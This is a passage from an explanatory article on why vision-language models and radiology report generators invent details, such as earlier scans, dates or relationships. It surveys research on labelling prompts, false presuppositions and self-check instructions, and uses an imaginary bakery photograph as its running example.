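Banerjee and colleagues' figures suggest that the model in the second row invented earlier scans because it was imitating training reports that still cited them. GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references, so by the keyword count the 19,806 edited reports still contained 23,169 lines that cited an earlier scan, or about 1.17 per report. The model wrote 1.28 such lines per report, which is quite close to that rate. The RadTex result, where the cleaning was much more thorough, also supports this explanation. It is simpler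 than the conclusion Banerjee and colleagues draw from the second row, that better data alone can't stop a model from inventing earlier scans.

### Giving the model the earlier scan

The alternative is to leave the comparisons in the training reports and give the model the scans they refer to. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares two trained versions of MedGemma-4B, a small medical model. One learned to write reports from a single image. The other also received additional views, the reason for the scan, technical details, and up to two earlier studies. The researchers tested both versions without the extra material and searched their reports for 33 words and phrases that suggest a comparison.

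The share of reports with such wording fell from 22.9% to 10.7% in the findings section, which describes the scan, and from 43.8% to 25.8% in the impression section, which summarises and interprets it. Presumably the second version had learned to associate comparisons with earlier studies. Without the extra material, it was mostly slightly more accurate than the first version, so this remedy avoided the trade-off seen with preference training.

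A quarter of the impressions is still a lot, though some of these may be harmless, since the search list includes words like "recent" and "developing". But a patient's first scan in the data may not have been their first scan ever, so some training reports probably still refer to examinations that the model didn't receive. Better detection would help separate these cases. Wang, Figueredo and colleagues (2026), in *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation*, used language models to identify sentences that compare scans and reached an F1 score of 94.0%, against 82.7% for existing methods.

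Newer models also have this fault. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025), which compared five models with radiologists on emergency department scans, shows examples in which MAIRA-2 and Lingshu wrote comparison statements. For a man with a collapsed lung, MedVersa hallucinated a statement about communication with a physician. Radiologists record such conversations in their reports, so the model probably learned this kind of sentence from real reports too, and reproduced it when no conversation had taken place.

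Past images and reports can also introduce errors. *SURE-Med* (2025) warns that models with access to this history may write things that don't match the current image, and proposes passing on only the earlier report entries that fit it. A fluid collection in last month's report is a supplied fact about last month, but the report doesn't support a claim that the fluid is still there after it has drained. *TALON* (2026) is also based on the view that more history isn't automatically better, and keeps a direct route from the current scan to the report for cases where the history is missing or unhelpful.

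Models given an earlier scan can still invent findings in the current one. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) includes a case in which several models received a current and an earlier chest X-ray, labelled as such, from a patient on the second day of antibiotics. GPT-5.4 and the developer's own model correctly described how the patient's condition had worsened. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview wrongly reported an enlarged heart. Claude Opus 4.7 missed a large collection of fluid and reported central venous catheters on both sides, which were not there. A company chose this single case for a report on its own product, so it is weak evidence of which model is more reliable.

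## How to ask for a labelled description

Someone with an old photograph can't change the captions a model learned from, but can choose what to ask it for. The least strict request is to describe only what is visible. Stricter requests ask the model to separate description from interpretation, label every statement, give evidence for each one, and list what can't be determined from the picture. Only experiments can show whether such requests make a model invent less.

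### Only what is visible

The simplest instruction goes in with the image:

> Describe only what another person could check by looking at this picture. Leave out relationships, feelings, anything that happened before or after, and any date or name not written in the picture.

For the bakery print, a model that followed the instruction would describe only the people, the shop front, the letters on the sign and the dark band. Without the exception for written dates, it would also omit any date painted on the shop front.

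An instruction to describe only what is visible may suit a blind user. But the owner of the print can already see the band and would like to know what such bands meant, which the instruction forbids the model to explain. The output also doesn't mention what was left out, so a reader can't tell whether the model omitted the woman's relation to the children because nothing indicates it or because the user ruled out relationships.

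A list of forbidden topics does not settle every case either. COCO's caption writers worked under a similar list and still guessed at people's gender when the photograph did not make it clear.

The wording also presupposes an image. In the mirage experiments, telling models to rely on the visual evidence made most of them describe missing images more often. A user can at least tell the model to stop if no image has arrived.

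### Description first, interpretation second

A user can get an interpretation and see what it is based on by making two requests. The first is the visible-only request. In the second, the user gives the model the resulting description, asks what it suggests, and tells the model to quote the words each suggestion is based on. For example, the model can support "possibly in mourning" by quoting "a dark band around one sleeve", but it has no words to quote for the year 1918.

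Radiologists divide their reports in a similar way. "Opacity in the lower right lung" goes under findings and "probable pneumonia" under impression, so a colleague who doubts the diagnosis can still use the finding. But not everything under findings is necessarily visible on the current scan, because that section also includes comparisons with earlier scans.

The user has to decide whether the second pass gets the image again. If it gets only the text, the model can't use anything the first pass overlooked and will tend to accept the first pass's mistakes. For example, if the description already contains "a mourning band", the second pass may infer "widow" without questioning the band. If the second pass also gets the image, it can pick up missed details, but the description no longer limits what it can draw on.

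Asking what the existing details suggest is probably safer than asking for more details. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, asking for more made models invent objects sooner.

### A label on every statement

A user can also get the whole description in one answer by asking the model to write one claim per line and mark each as visible, inferred, supplied or unknown. The prompt has to define these labels, because a model may otherwise mark any plausible claim as "inferred".

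Jing, Li and colleagues (2023) printed a complete labelling prompt in *FaithScore*. To score how faithful a model's answers were to a picture, they first had to separate description from analysis. They gave ChatGPT a finished answer and asked it to label each sub-sentence, a stretch of text between punctuation marks, as descriptive (D) or analytical (A). In one sample answer, the mention of a white bird is labelled D, and the statement that it is likely a swan is labelled A.

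On 1,382 sub-sentences that people had also labelled, ChatGPT agreed with the majority label 90.74% of the time. The answers averaged 7.68 sub-sentences, so that is about seven wrong labels for every ten answers. LLaMA-7B, a small open model, agreed only about 70% of the time.

ChatGPT received the text of the answer but not the picture, so it could judge only the wording. It would label "A black sheep is grazing" as descriptive whether or not the picture showed a sheep. The worked examples in the prompt also include some odd labels. One labels an airplane "being resupplied with food by the food service truck" as descriptive, although a still picture might show only a truck beside a plane. A model is likely to copy such choices from the examples in a labelling prompt.

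Stefanini, Cornia and colleagues (2019) used different labels in *Artpedia*. They collected 28,212 sentences about 2,930 paintings from Wikipedia and sorted them by hand into 9,173 visual sentences and 19,039 contextual ones, which cover things such as the painter, the historical background and the museum that owns the work.

*Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) presents M-HalDetect, a collection of 16,000 descriptions of everyday photographs, written by the model InstructBLIP and marked up by people. The labels are "accurate", "inaccurate", "analysis" and, as a last resort, "unsure". "Analysis" means interpretation that isn't grounded in anything visible, and annotators were to mark it "inaccurate" if it wasn't plausible.

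*SAFE-MR* (Ni, 2026) describes a system for checking social media posts that combine a picture with text. The system breaks each post into single claims and records whether each claim appears in the text or the system inferred it from the image. It never counts a date or place as observed unless it is visible.

These schemes were built for different purposes. For comparison, the last column shows where each would most likely put "her husband fell in France".

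| Scheme | Unit | Labels | "Her husband fell in France" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stefanini and colleagues | Whole sentence | Visual, contextual | Contextual, next to facts from real records |
| Gunjal and colleagues | Part of a sentence | Accurate, inaccurate, analysis, unsure | Inaccurate or analysis, depending on whether the annotator finds it plausible |
| Jing and colleagues | Sub-sentence | Descriptive, analytical | Either one, but only descriptive statements go on to a check against the image |
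| Ni | Single claim | Asserted by the text, inferred from the image | Asserted by the text if the caption contains it, and then in need of outside evidence |

None of the four has a label for statements that rest on nothing. In a prompt, "unknown" has to do that work.

A prompt should also require one claim per line, because a single sentence can mix what is visible with what is inferred. One sentence that Stefanini and colleagues count as visual describes a young woman in peasant dress balancing "a stick (likely her crook)" across her shoulders. The stick is visible and the crook is an inference, but the sentence has only one label. "A war widow stands outside the shop" has the same problem.

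A model can also put unsupported text under a loosely defined label. Gunjal and colleagues trained a checker with two classes, counting analysis as accurate, and it gave analysis very high scores. Ranking answers by those scores would have favoured descriptions with more commentary and fewer checkable claims, so they switched to a checker with a separate class for analysis. Jing and colleagues never check analytical statements against the picture, and these made up nearly half of their annotated material. Similarly, a model that labelled the whole bakery history "inferred" would have met a request for labels without removing any of the inventions.

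Library cataloguers faced this problem long before language models existed. RBMS, a section of the US Association of College and Research Libraries, publishes a manual for cataloguing pictures, *Descriptive Cataloging of Rare Materials (Graphics)* (2013). Under its rules, cataloguers copy a title from text that the maker put on or with the picture. If there is none, they make one up and put it in square brackets. The bakery print might become "[Woman and two children in front of a bakery]". According to RBMS's *Descriptive Cataloging of Rare Materials (Serials)* (2008), the brackets "immediately and unambiguously" identify text as supplied or interpolated.

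Under IASA's *1.A. Preliminary rule*, a cataloguing rule for sound and film archives, cataloguers put information in brackets if they know it, think it probable or have devised it, and add a question mark if it is uncertain. Readers can't tell from the brackets alone where the words came from, so a fact from a reliable register, a good guess and a made-up title can all look the same.

### A table of claims and grounds

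The rules for cataloguing pictures require a note whenever a cataloguer takes a title or date from anywhere other than the maker's own text. The note must name the source or, if the cataloguer guessed, give the basis of the guess. The Collation's *Picture cataloging*, a post on the Folger Shakespeare Library's site by the manual's lead editor, gives the example of an undated print of Shakespeare characters, which the cataloguer dated "[ca. 1840]" with the note "Date based on clothing style." The rules allow even a weak basis if the note states it, and the editor adds that "Date based on wild guess" would have been equally legitimate.

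A user can ask a model to put the labelled description in a table. Each row has a claim, its label, the visible detail or named source it rests on, at least one alternative reading, and the evidence that would settle the matter. For the band on the sleeve, the claim might be that she is in mourning, and the alternative that the band is a sleeve garter. A second photograph of her from the same week, with or without the band, would help to decide between them.

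When filling in the column for what would settle a claim, it is easy to mistake related evidence for decisive evidence. Ni illustrates this with a real aerial photograph of a flood and a deliberately false caption that places it in "City A" in 2025. The flooding is visible, but a news report that City A flooded in 2025 wouldn't confirm the caption, because it doesn't connect this picture to that flood. The record of the picture's origin settles the question because it places the photograph in Mabi, Japan, in July 2018. Similarly, a war memorial listing a baker from the right town wouldn't show that the woman in the print was his widow.

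Ni's records also mark whether contradicting a claim would change what the post as a whole conveys, and a labelled description could usefully do the same. It would matter little if the sign belonged to a grocer, but if the band is a garter, nothing else in the print suggests a widow. A user short of time can ask for rival readings only of claims that would change the overall meaning if they were wrong.

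Because the model has to fill the evidence column, it may write a claim first and then find a detail in the picture to support it. OpenAI's outside testers got GPT-4V to produce stereotyped explanations by making it choose an answer and then justify it. Similarly, a model that has already dated a picture to 1918 can always cite "the style of the clothes". The prompt should therefore ask for the visible details first and allow only claims that start from one of them, though a model can break that rule too.

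Pointing to evidence is also a separate skill, which models may lack. *MuSciClaims* (Lal, Kashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell if scientific figures with several panels supported, contradicted or had no bearing on a claim. On the biology figures, GPT-4o's F1 score fell from 0.56 to 0.47 when it first had to name the relevant panels, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open model InternVL3 did as well with this step as without it. Only about half of the panels GPT-4o named were relevant. The models did better when the researchers told them which panel to look at or showed them only that panel. These are older models, and a sleeve in a snapshot is easier to find than one panel in a page of charts. Still, a user with a specific question about the band could try uploading a close-up of the sleeve.

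Rival readings can also become a formality. A model that must give one may choose a weak one, which makes its preferred reading look stronger. For the claim that the woman is the children's mother, a model could fill the cell with "she may be a passer-by", but a family would want to rule out the possibility that she is their aunt.

Some users will want a number instead of a word. *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026) has models estimate how probable a claim is given only the evidence presented, so a plausible but unsupported claim gets a low score. The researchers worked with video, sound and text, not photographs. Their prompt for sound recordings uses a scale from 100%, where the recording contains exactly what is claimed, to 0%, where it has no bearing on the claim or contradicts it.

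On such a scale, "her husband fell in France" and "her husband did not fall in France" both score close to zero, because the print supports neither. The score measures support rather than probability, since the probabilities of a statement and its opposite normally add up to 100%. A reader who sees 0% beside a claim will probably think it is false. The label "unknown" avoids that misunderstanding and distinguishes a claim the picture leaves open from one it contradicts, such as "the woman is alone".

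Numbers are more useful for real inferences, where the question is how strong the support is, if the model can estimate that strength. When Qwen3-VL-32B judged claims about videos in these tests, the claims it scored lowest had an average human rating of about 0.6.

### A list of what the picture cannot tell

All the methods so far depend on the model detecting that something is missing. A required list removes that dependence. The user writes down the questions people usually have about a photograph (when, where, who, how the people are related, what happened before and after), and the model must fill in an entry for each, writing "unknown" if necessary.

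This approach sorts questions instead of statements, and researchers have also tried it with paintings. They later built a set of questions and answers from *Artpedia*, and *Understanding and Creating Art with AI* (2021), a review, describes a system that first decides whether a question is visual or contextual. "What does the sign say?" is visual, while "What was her name?" is contextual unless someone wrote her name on the print.

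The list should probably go at the start of the answer, because a model that has already written "Year: unknown" should be less likely to go on to invent a history. This is a guess based on how the models work, and nobody seems to have tested it.

The list covers only the questions on it, so a model could mark the year and the names unknown and still invent a fire that destroyed the shop. Readers will also learn to skip the list if it is always the same. Because "unknown" is an easy answer, a model may use it even when there is a clue, which is a false abstention. For example, the exact year of the bakery print is unknown, but the clothes narrow it down.

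"Unknown" should also mean that the evidence is missing. This differs from "unsure" in M-HalDetect, which annotators use for passages they can't place in any category. People don't always agree on whether evidence is missing. In Ni's study, two people independently judged whether the material supplied with a post was enough to decide a claim, and they disagreed on 108 of 600 cases.

### A complete prompt

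The prompt below combines these methods. The prompt and answer are examples written for this text. No model produced the answer, and the photograph is imaginary.

> I am sending you one image. If none has arrived, say so and stop. Otherwise, answer in four parts, with one claim per line. In part 1, "Unknown", list the exact date, place, names, how the people are related, their work, what happened before and after, and who took the picture. Write "unknown" beside each one that neither the image nor my text settles, and add "see part 3" if the image offers a clue. In part 2, "Visible", list what another person could check by looking at the image alone. Copy any writing exactly, and put [---] where letters are missing instead of completing the word. In part 3, "Inferred", make a table with columns for the claim, the detail from part 2 that it rests on, a rival reading that fits the same detail,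 and what would settle it. Leave out any claim for which you cannot name a detail from part 2. In part 4, "Supplied", list any facts from my text that you use, with their source, and state whether the image agrees with, contradicts or has no bearing on each one. Treat anything my question takes for granted as my statement, not as a fact. Do not add a summary or a story. If I ask for a story later, put it under the heading "Fiction" and never use it as a source.

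This version has no label column because the headings now give the labels. If the user sends the bakery photograph with only this prompt, the model might respond as follows.

> **Part 1, Unknown.** The exact date, the place, the people's names, how they are related, their work, what happened before and after, and who took the picture are all unknown. The sign shows part of a business name, and part 3 discusses the date and how the people are related. **Part 2, Visible.** The black-and-white picture shows a woman and two children standing close together in front of a shop. The sign above them reads "[---]SON AND SON, BAKERS". The woman has a dark band around one sleeve, and all three wear long, old-fashioned coats. **Part 3, Inferred.**

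| Claim | Rests on | Rival reading | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop is a bakery | "BAKERS" on the sign | The sign belongs to the house next door | A wider view of the street |
| The woman may be in mourning | Dark band on one sleeve | A sleeve garter or an armband of office | Other photographs of her from the same weeks |
| She may be the children's mother | They stand close together | Their aunt or a nursemaid | A family album with names |
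| The picture may date from about 1900 to 1930 | The long coats | Old coats still in use later | A studio stamp or a note on the back |

> Part 4, Supplied. Nothing.

The second description adds the coats because a date range has to rest on a detail that another person can find, and "the clothes" is too vague for that. It mentions the back of the print only as a place to look. The owner knows the back is blank, but the model received only a scan of the front.

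Set beside the invented history, the same answer looks like this:

| Invented history | Labelled description |
|---|---|
| "This 1918 photograph" | Exact date unknown, perhaps 1900 to 1930 from the coats |
| "a war widow" | A dark band is visible, and mourning is one reading of it |
| "her two children" | Two children are visible, and she may be their mother |
| "the family bakery" | "BAKERS" is visible, but whether she worked or lived there is unknown |
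| "her husband, who fell in France that spring" | No such claim |
| "She ran the shop alone until her son was old enough" | What happened afterwards is unknown |

The labelled version is duller and takes longer to read, but it gives the owner three or four things to do next, such as looking through albums for the same band.

### What the user says

Suppose the owner writes, "This is my great-grandmother in 1921, with her three children." The woman's identity, the year and the number of children go under "supplied", with the owner as the source. The model should also point out that the picture shows only two children. The third may have been ill that day or holding the camera, but the model would be inventing again if it chose one of these explanations.

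A claim should keep its source. If the owner mentioned 1921 at the start of a conversation, an answer ten questions later should still read "1921, according to you". It should also keep the owner's doubts, so that "I think it was about 1921" doesn't become "1921". Two statements from the same origin count as one. Ni's system treats copied news reports this way, and the same applies to three cousins who heard the date from one aunt.

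Questions can also contain claims. "Which regiment did her husband serve in?" presupposes that she had a husband and that he served in a regiment. Under the prompt above, the model has to list both as claims from the user that the picture neither supports nor contradicts. Which regiment it was remains unknown.

### Partly legible writing

The visible part of the sign is "SON AND SON, BAKERS". It is easy to fill in the missing letters because there are many likely completions, such as Dawson, Johnson and Wilson, but any full surname is at best an inference.

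Scholars who publish ancient inscriptions face the same problem with broken stones, and since the 1930s many of them have used a shared set of marks called the Leiden Conventions. Square brackets enclose lost letters that the editor has restored. Round brackets enclose the rest of a word that the carver abbreviated, and a dot under a letter means that the traces are too damaged to identify it without the context. Dashes between square brackets mark a gap of unknown length that the editor can't restore. An editor who thinks the missing letters are "Daw" would write "[Daw]son and Son", and one who can't tell what is missing or how long the gap is would write "[---]son and Son".

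Picture cataloguers use similar marks with different meanings. The library record for a print of Henry VIII expands the shortened word "GRĀ" in its title to "gra[tia]", using square brackets where an editor of inscriptions would use round ones. RBMS's 2016 manual, *Descriptive Cataloging of Rare Materials (Manuscripts)*, doesn't use brackets for supplied information. A prompt therefore needs definitions of its marks, and so does an answer that somebody else may read.

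Lost words can sometimes be recovered from sources outside the picture. The 2013 manual gives the example of a 1776 print trimmed below the title, which removed the publisher's name and address. Cataloguers may take these from a complete copy if they note where they found them and describe the damage to their own copy. For the bakery, a street directory might list "Dawson and Son, Bakers" at the right address. The name would then come from the directory, and the sign would be consistent with it.

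Even letters that look complete may be misread. Ni's system treats text that software has read from an image as a "noisy observation" and records its source. A user can similarly ask the model to put a question mark after any doubtful letter, which at least shows where to look again.

### A request for fiction

If the owner of the photograph asks for a short story based on it, the model can invent a war widow whose husband died in France. Labelling each sentence would ruin the story, so the model should put it under a heading that identifies it as fiction and keep it out of the description. It can add a line afterwards that names the details taken from the picture, in this case the three people, the sign and the band.

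If the owner's next question is "When did he die?", the model may answer from the story as if it were a record. It should answer that he dies in the spring of 1918 in the story, and that the photograph doesn't show whether he existed. People also copy stories into family trees without the heading, so it helps to give the characters made-up names, especially when the user has supplied a real one, and to put the word "fiction" in the story's title as well as above it.

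## Whether instructions reduce invention

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no direct test of whether asking a model to separate what is visible from what it infers reduces invention, so the evidence is indirect and such prompts rest on guesses about how models behave. Researchers could run a simple test by giving a model the same photographs twice, once with a plain request for a description and once with an instruction to separate the visible from the inferred, and having people count the invented claims in both sets of answers. *NOBODY Was There* (2026), a study of captions that mention people without good reason, includes a "visible only" addition to the prompt in its code, but none of its reported results use it.

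Counting inventions would not be enough anyway, because the count can fall for different reasons. With the bakery print, the model might drop "1918" and "war widow" and keep the rest, which is what the user wants. It might keep both claims and call them inferences. Or it might write only "A woman stands outside a shop", which invents nothing but leaves out the children, the sign and the band.

### Fewer invented objects, and fewer real ones

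The nearest thing to a direct test is about objects. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, wrote a set of prompts meant to stop InstructBLIP, an open model from 2023, from inventing objects. They put one of these prompts, picked at random, in front of each request to describe a COCO photograph. To score the answers they used CHAIR, which compares the set of objects a description names, $\hat{O}$, with the set of objects in the picture, $O$. They also measured coverage, the share of the picture's objects that the description names:

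$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{|\hat{O} \setminus O|}{|\hat{O}|} \qquad\qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|\hat{O} \cap O|}{|O|}$$

With the prompts, the share of named objects that weren't in the picture fell from 25.8% to 20.9%. The share of descriptions with at least one such object fell from 59.1% to 45.1%. But coverage also fell, from 71.3% to 63.1%.

If a set of photographs contained 100 objects in all, the model without the prompts would name roughly 71 of them and add 25 that aren't there. With the prompts, it would name about 63 and add 17. The prompts would therefore remove about one real object for every invented one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which real objects are left out, and in the bakery print that could be the band.

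Reducing invention can lower coverage much further. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the same model with CHAIR as the reward, it learned to name very few objects, and coverage fell to 20.6%. When they rewarded coverage as well, only 6.8% of the named objects were invented and coverage stayed at 70.2%. A model can therefore invent less without covering less, although this result came from training rather than a prompt.

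Other attempts to reduce invention also shorten the answers. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026), a change to the model's internal workings reduced invented objects, but the average description shrank from 61.1 to 29.6 words and the share of real objects named fell from 0.78 to 0.70.

*Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows how to spot an improvement that comes mainly from shorter descriptions. VTI, an existing method, cut the share of descriptions with an invented object from 53% to 36%, but it also made descriptions 18% shorter, and the share of named objects that were invented did not improve. Shorter descriptions can improve that second measure too, because inventions tend to come late in a description, as *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*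 (2025) also found. A prompt that only made the model stop sooner would therefore improve both scores.

A bigger limitation for old photographs is that these scores count only objects, so "a war widow in 1918" could pass without a penalty. *Look Closer!* (2025) also scores relationships, but its scoring instructions assign 2 penalty points for an object that isn't there and only 1 for a wrong relationship or attribute.

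### The same guesses under a new label

A labelling prompt may change "a dog" to "possibly a dog" without making the model less likely to mention a dog. The scoring rule determines whether this counts as an improvement.

Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, collected 25,497 mentions of objects from image descriptions by five open models. They separated mentions that assert an object is in the picture from mentions that don't, such as "possibly a remote control" or "no cars are visible". Depending on the model, the hallucination measure CHAIR counted 49 to 59% of the hedged mentions as hallucinations. THRONE, a newer measure that asks a language model whether the description implies the object is there, counted 55 to 62% of them. CHAIR also counted 30 to 68% of the denials as hallucinations.

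CHAIR has this flaw because it checks only whether the object is in the picture, not what the description claims about it. If there is no dog, "possibly a dog" scores as badly as "a dog". As Hsu and colleagues point out, a method could improve its score just by making a model hedge or deny less often, which is the opposite of what a labelling prompt is meant to do.

Unlike CHAIR, the rules that Mickus and colleagues gave their annotators exempt expressions of uncertainty. If a prompt made the model add "possibly" to every invention, it would seem to have removed them all under these rules, but the CHAIR score would not change.

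A fair test of labelling would therefore have to check whether each claim marked "inferred" is based on something in the picture. Filtering claims by their wording cannot replace that check. When Hsu and colleagues removed mentions that asserted nothing before scoring, they also removed real hallucinations, probably because the models use similar wording for both.

### Questions that contain a false claim

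The evidence that prompts can cause invention is much better. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, built a test called HalluScope from two sets of about 3,000 COCO photographs each. For each photograph, they picked an object that was there, an unrelated object that wasn't, and an absent object that usually appears with the things shown. In one baseball scene, these were a bat, a statue and a baseball cap.

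The researchers asked whether each object was present. They also asked a question that assumed the plausible but absent object was there, such as "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" A good answer points out that there is no cap. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the set based on COCO's own object labels.

| Model | Object is present | Unrelated object is absent | Plausible object is absent | Question presupposes the plausible object |
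|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

The models did well on the first two kinds of question, so poor visual recognition doesn't explain their errors on the others. Every model did worse when the absent object was one likely to appear in the scene, and worse still when the question assumed it was there. So a model may answer correctly that there is no cap when asked directly, but still describe the cap's logo when a question assumes there is one.

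Part of the last drop may come from the form of the question. The model can answer "Is there a cap?" with "no", but a question about the logo requires it to object without being asked. Software did the final check that the objects were absent, so some labels may be wrong. These are also all small open models, and larger commercial ones may do better.

Khayatan and colleagues then trained two of the models to object more often. Their method, HalluVL-DPO, uses direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and dispreferred answers and also reduced invented comparisons in X-ray reports. To get the pairs, they showed a model artificially generated pictures with either a true hint about the contents, which led to better answers, or a false one, which led to worse answers. A language model rated how clearly the answers in each pair differed on a scale from 1 to 3, and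 pairs with a clearer difference counted for more in training.

An early version of this procedure could teach the model to write very short or very long descriptions. The researchers countered this partly by adding hints on both sides of a pair, so that the two answers had similar lengths.

They trained each model on 20,000 examples and tested it on HalluScope and on CP-Bench, an existing test that includes questions with true presuppositions. All figures are percentages.

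| Measure | LLaVA-1.5-7B before | After | Qwen2-VL-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a false presupposition (HalluScope) | 5.9 | 84.7 | 58.0 | 82.8 |
| Correct when the presupposition is false (CP-Bench) | 0.5 | 73.5 | 19.2 | 75.0 |
| Correct when the presupposition is true (CP-Bench) | 100 | 72.4 | 88.0 | 69.6 |
| Recognises an object that is present (HalluScope) | 94.9 | 84.3 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
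| Descriptions with an invented object | 53.0 | 14.8 | 37.8 | 19.4 |

The third row shows the drawback of training. LLaVA originally answered every question with a true presupposition correctly, because it accepted almost any presupposition, but after training it got more than a quarter of these questions wrong. A user who asks about the band on the woman's sleeve might now be wrongly told that there isn't one.

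The training made the models more likely to object, but it also made them better at telling false presuppositions from true ones. LLaVA's average score across the two types rose from 50% to 73%, and Qwen2-VL's rose from 54% to 72%. If LLaVA had only become more likely to object, its gain on false presuppositions would have roughly cancelled its loss on true ones, and its average would have stayed near 50%.

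False numbers in a prompt mislead models much as false objects do. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Janus-Pro-7B on photographs whose objects they could count correctly when asked. The researchers then overstated the number by one to five, for example by asking for a description of "the four waterlilies" in a picture of three. On average, LLaVA-OneVision repeated the false number in 43% of its answers, Qwen2-VL in 57% and Janus-Pro in 64%.

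With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number but repeated the false one in roughly 20 to 40% of cases, mostly when it was off by one. With more than four objects, they repeated the false number up to 80 or 90% of the time, and the size of the error hardly mattered. One model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. The models were also less confident in their counts of larger groups, which may be why they repeated the false number more often.

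When the numbers are low, models most often accept small errors, such as an owner's caption that reads "my great-grandmother with her three children" above a picture of two. The researchers in this study switched off a few attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information from one token to another, and the models then repeated the false number only 1 to 10% of the time. An owner can't do this. The prompt for a labelled description instead tells the model to check the user's assumptions, but these experiments didn't test such an instruction.

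Text about a picture is not always harmful. In *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (2024), Mohanbabu and Pavel gave GPT-4V an image and the text of the web page around it. The share of inaccurate sentences was no higher than with the image alone, and blind and low-vision participants often preferred the descriptions that used the page text. This result doesn't conflict with HalluScope's, because HalluScope's questions were deliberately false, while the text on a web page usually concerns its pictures.

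### Prompts that rule out "I can't tell"

Some prompts contain no false claim but don't let the model say that something is unclear. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) used such a prompt to produce descriptions with plenty of hallucinations for people to examine. The prompt told the model to "make bold inferences" about blurry or hidden details instead of calling them unclear. The study gave this prompt to all three model versions it compared, so its results don't show how much invention the wording caused.

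Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, varied the wording of their prompts. They generated 600 artificial pictures in which the detail they asked about, such as the name on a badge or the time on a clock, was missing or illegible, so any specific answer was an invention. MiniCPM-V 2.6, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B each answered five prompts per picture, for 3,000 answers per model. The mildest prompt asked whether the detail was clearly visible, yes or no. The second asked the model to "please attempt" to transcribe it, and the strongest demanded it "without refusal, explanation, or deviation".

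Invention rose sharply from the first prompt to the second in all three models. It then fell at the third prompt for Qwen3-VL, the fourth for Qwen2-VL and the fifth for MiniCPM-V. Hong and colleagues suggest that forceful language can trigger a refusal, at a different point for each model. They claim in their introduction that stronger tones consistently lower the rate of hallucination, but in their conclusion that stronger prompts generally raise it. Neither claim fits the results by prompt level well.

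The comparison also has problems. The first prompt is a different task from the others, so tone alone doesn't explain the initial jump. In the published examples, the strongest prompt for clocks asks for the "name" on the clock instead of the time, apparently by mistake. A refusal can also be misleading without counting as an invention. In one example, the model declined to disclose the name on a badge for privacy reasons, which implies that the name was legible.

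In one published example, a model answered "No" when asked whether the time on a watch was clearly visible, then read it as about 3:13 when asked to transcribe it. For another unreadable clock, the model answered 10:10 to one of the prompts and remarked that advertisements often show this time. Asking whether something is legible before asking what it says takes little effort, and it fits with listing the unknowns first. But these were separate requests, so they don't show that a model will refrain from guessing after it has just written "not legible".

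Inviting a guess openly has not had a proper test either, since Asadi and colleagues' comparison with GPT-5.1 didn't count invented details.

### Telling the model to check

The instructions most like those in a labelled description tell the model to check what it sees. Huang, Zhang and Yu (2026) tested one such instruction on LLaVA-1.5-7B in *Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*. It told the model to ask itself, before answering, "Can I ACTUALLY see this object in the image?" and to answer yes only if the object was clearly visible.

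The 8,910 questions came from POPE, an established test of whether a model can tell if a given object is in a COCO photograph. POPE's makers chose the absent objects at random for the easiest of its three sets, used common objects for the next, and used objects that often appear with those in the photograph for the hardest. F1 combines the share of real objects the model recognised with the share of its yes answers that were right.

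| Absent objects | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | F1 without the check | F1 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88 | 89 | 0.896 | 0.889 |
| Common | 113 | 91 | 0.864 | 0.862 |
| Likely companions | 198 | 92 | 0.810 | 0.827 |

The check turned about 90 right answers wrong in every set, but the number of wrong answers it corrected varied. It helped with objects that the model would otherwise have guessed from context, and was useless or slightly harmful elsewhere.

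The instruction seems to have worked mainly by making the model less likely to answer yes. On the hardest set, the share of its yes answers that were right rose from 74.7% to 81.6%, but the share of real objects it recognised fell from 89.6% to 83.6%. In Nguyen and colleagues' descriptions, the prompts similarly removed real objects along with invented ones.

There is no sign that the check made the model use the image more. Huang and colleagues measured the model's attention on 500 of the questions. When the prompt included the check, the share of attention on the image fell in 29 of the model's 32 layers, and the instruction itself took up much of the attention in the first 16. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, and the researchers don't claim that this shift caused the change in answers.

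Because the check helps on some questions and hurts on others, they also tried using it only when the model's internal state suggested uncertainty. With LLaVA, they used it on 5 to 7% of the questions. This avoided the losses on the two easier sets, with F1 scores of 0.899 and 0.865, but lost most of the gain on the hardest set, which scored 0.812. For InstructBLIP, they used a simpler prompt, "Be careful." It lowered F1 from 0.887 to 0.874 on the easiest set when applied to every question, and made little or no difference on the others. Selective use improved F1 slightly on all three sets.

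Someone using a chat assistant can't see these internal signals. A reasonable substitute is to use the check only when asking about details the model could easily have guessed, such as a shop counter behind the bakery window.

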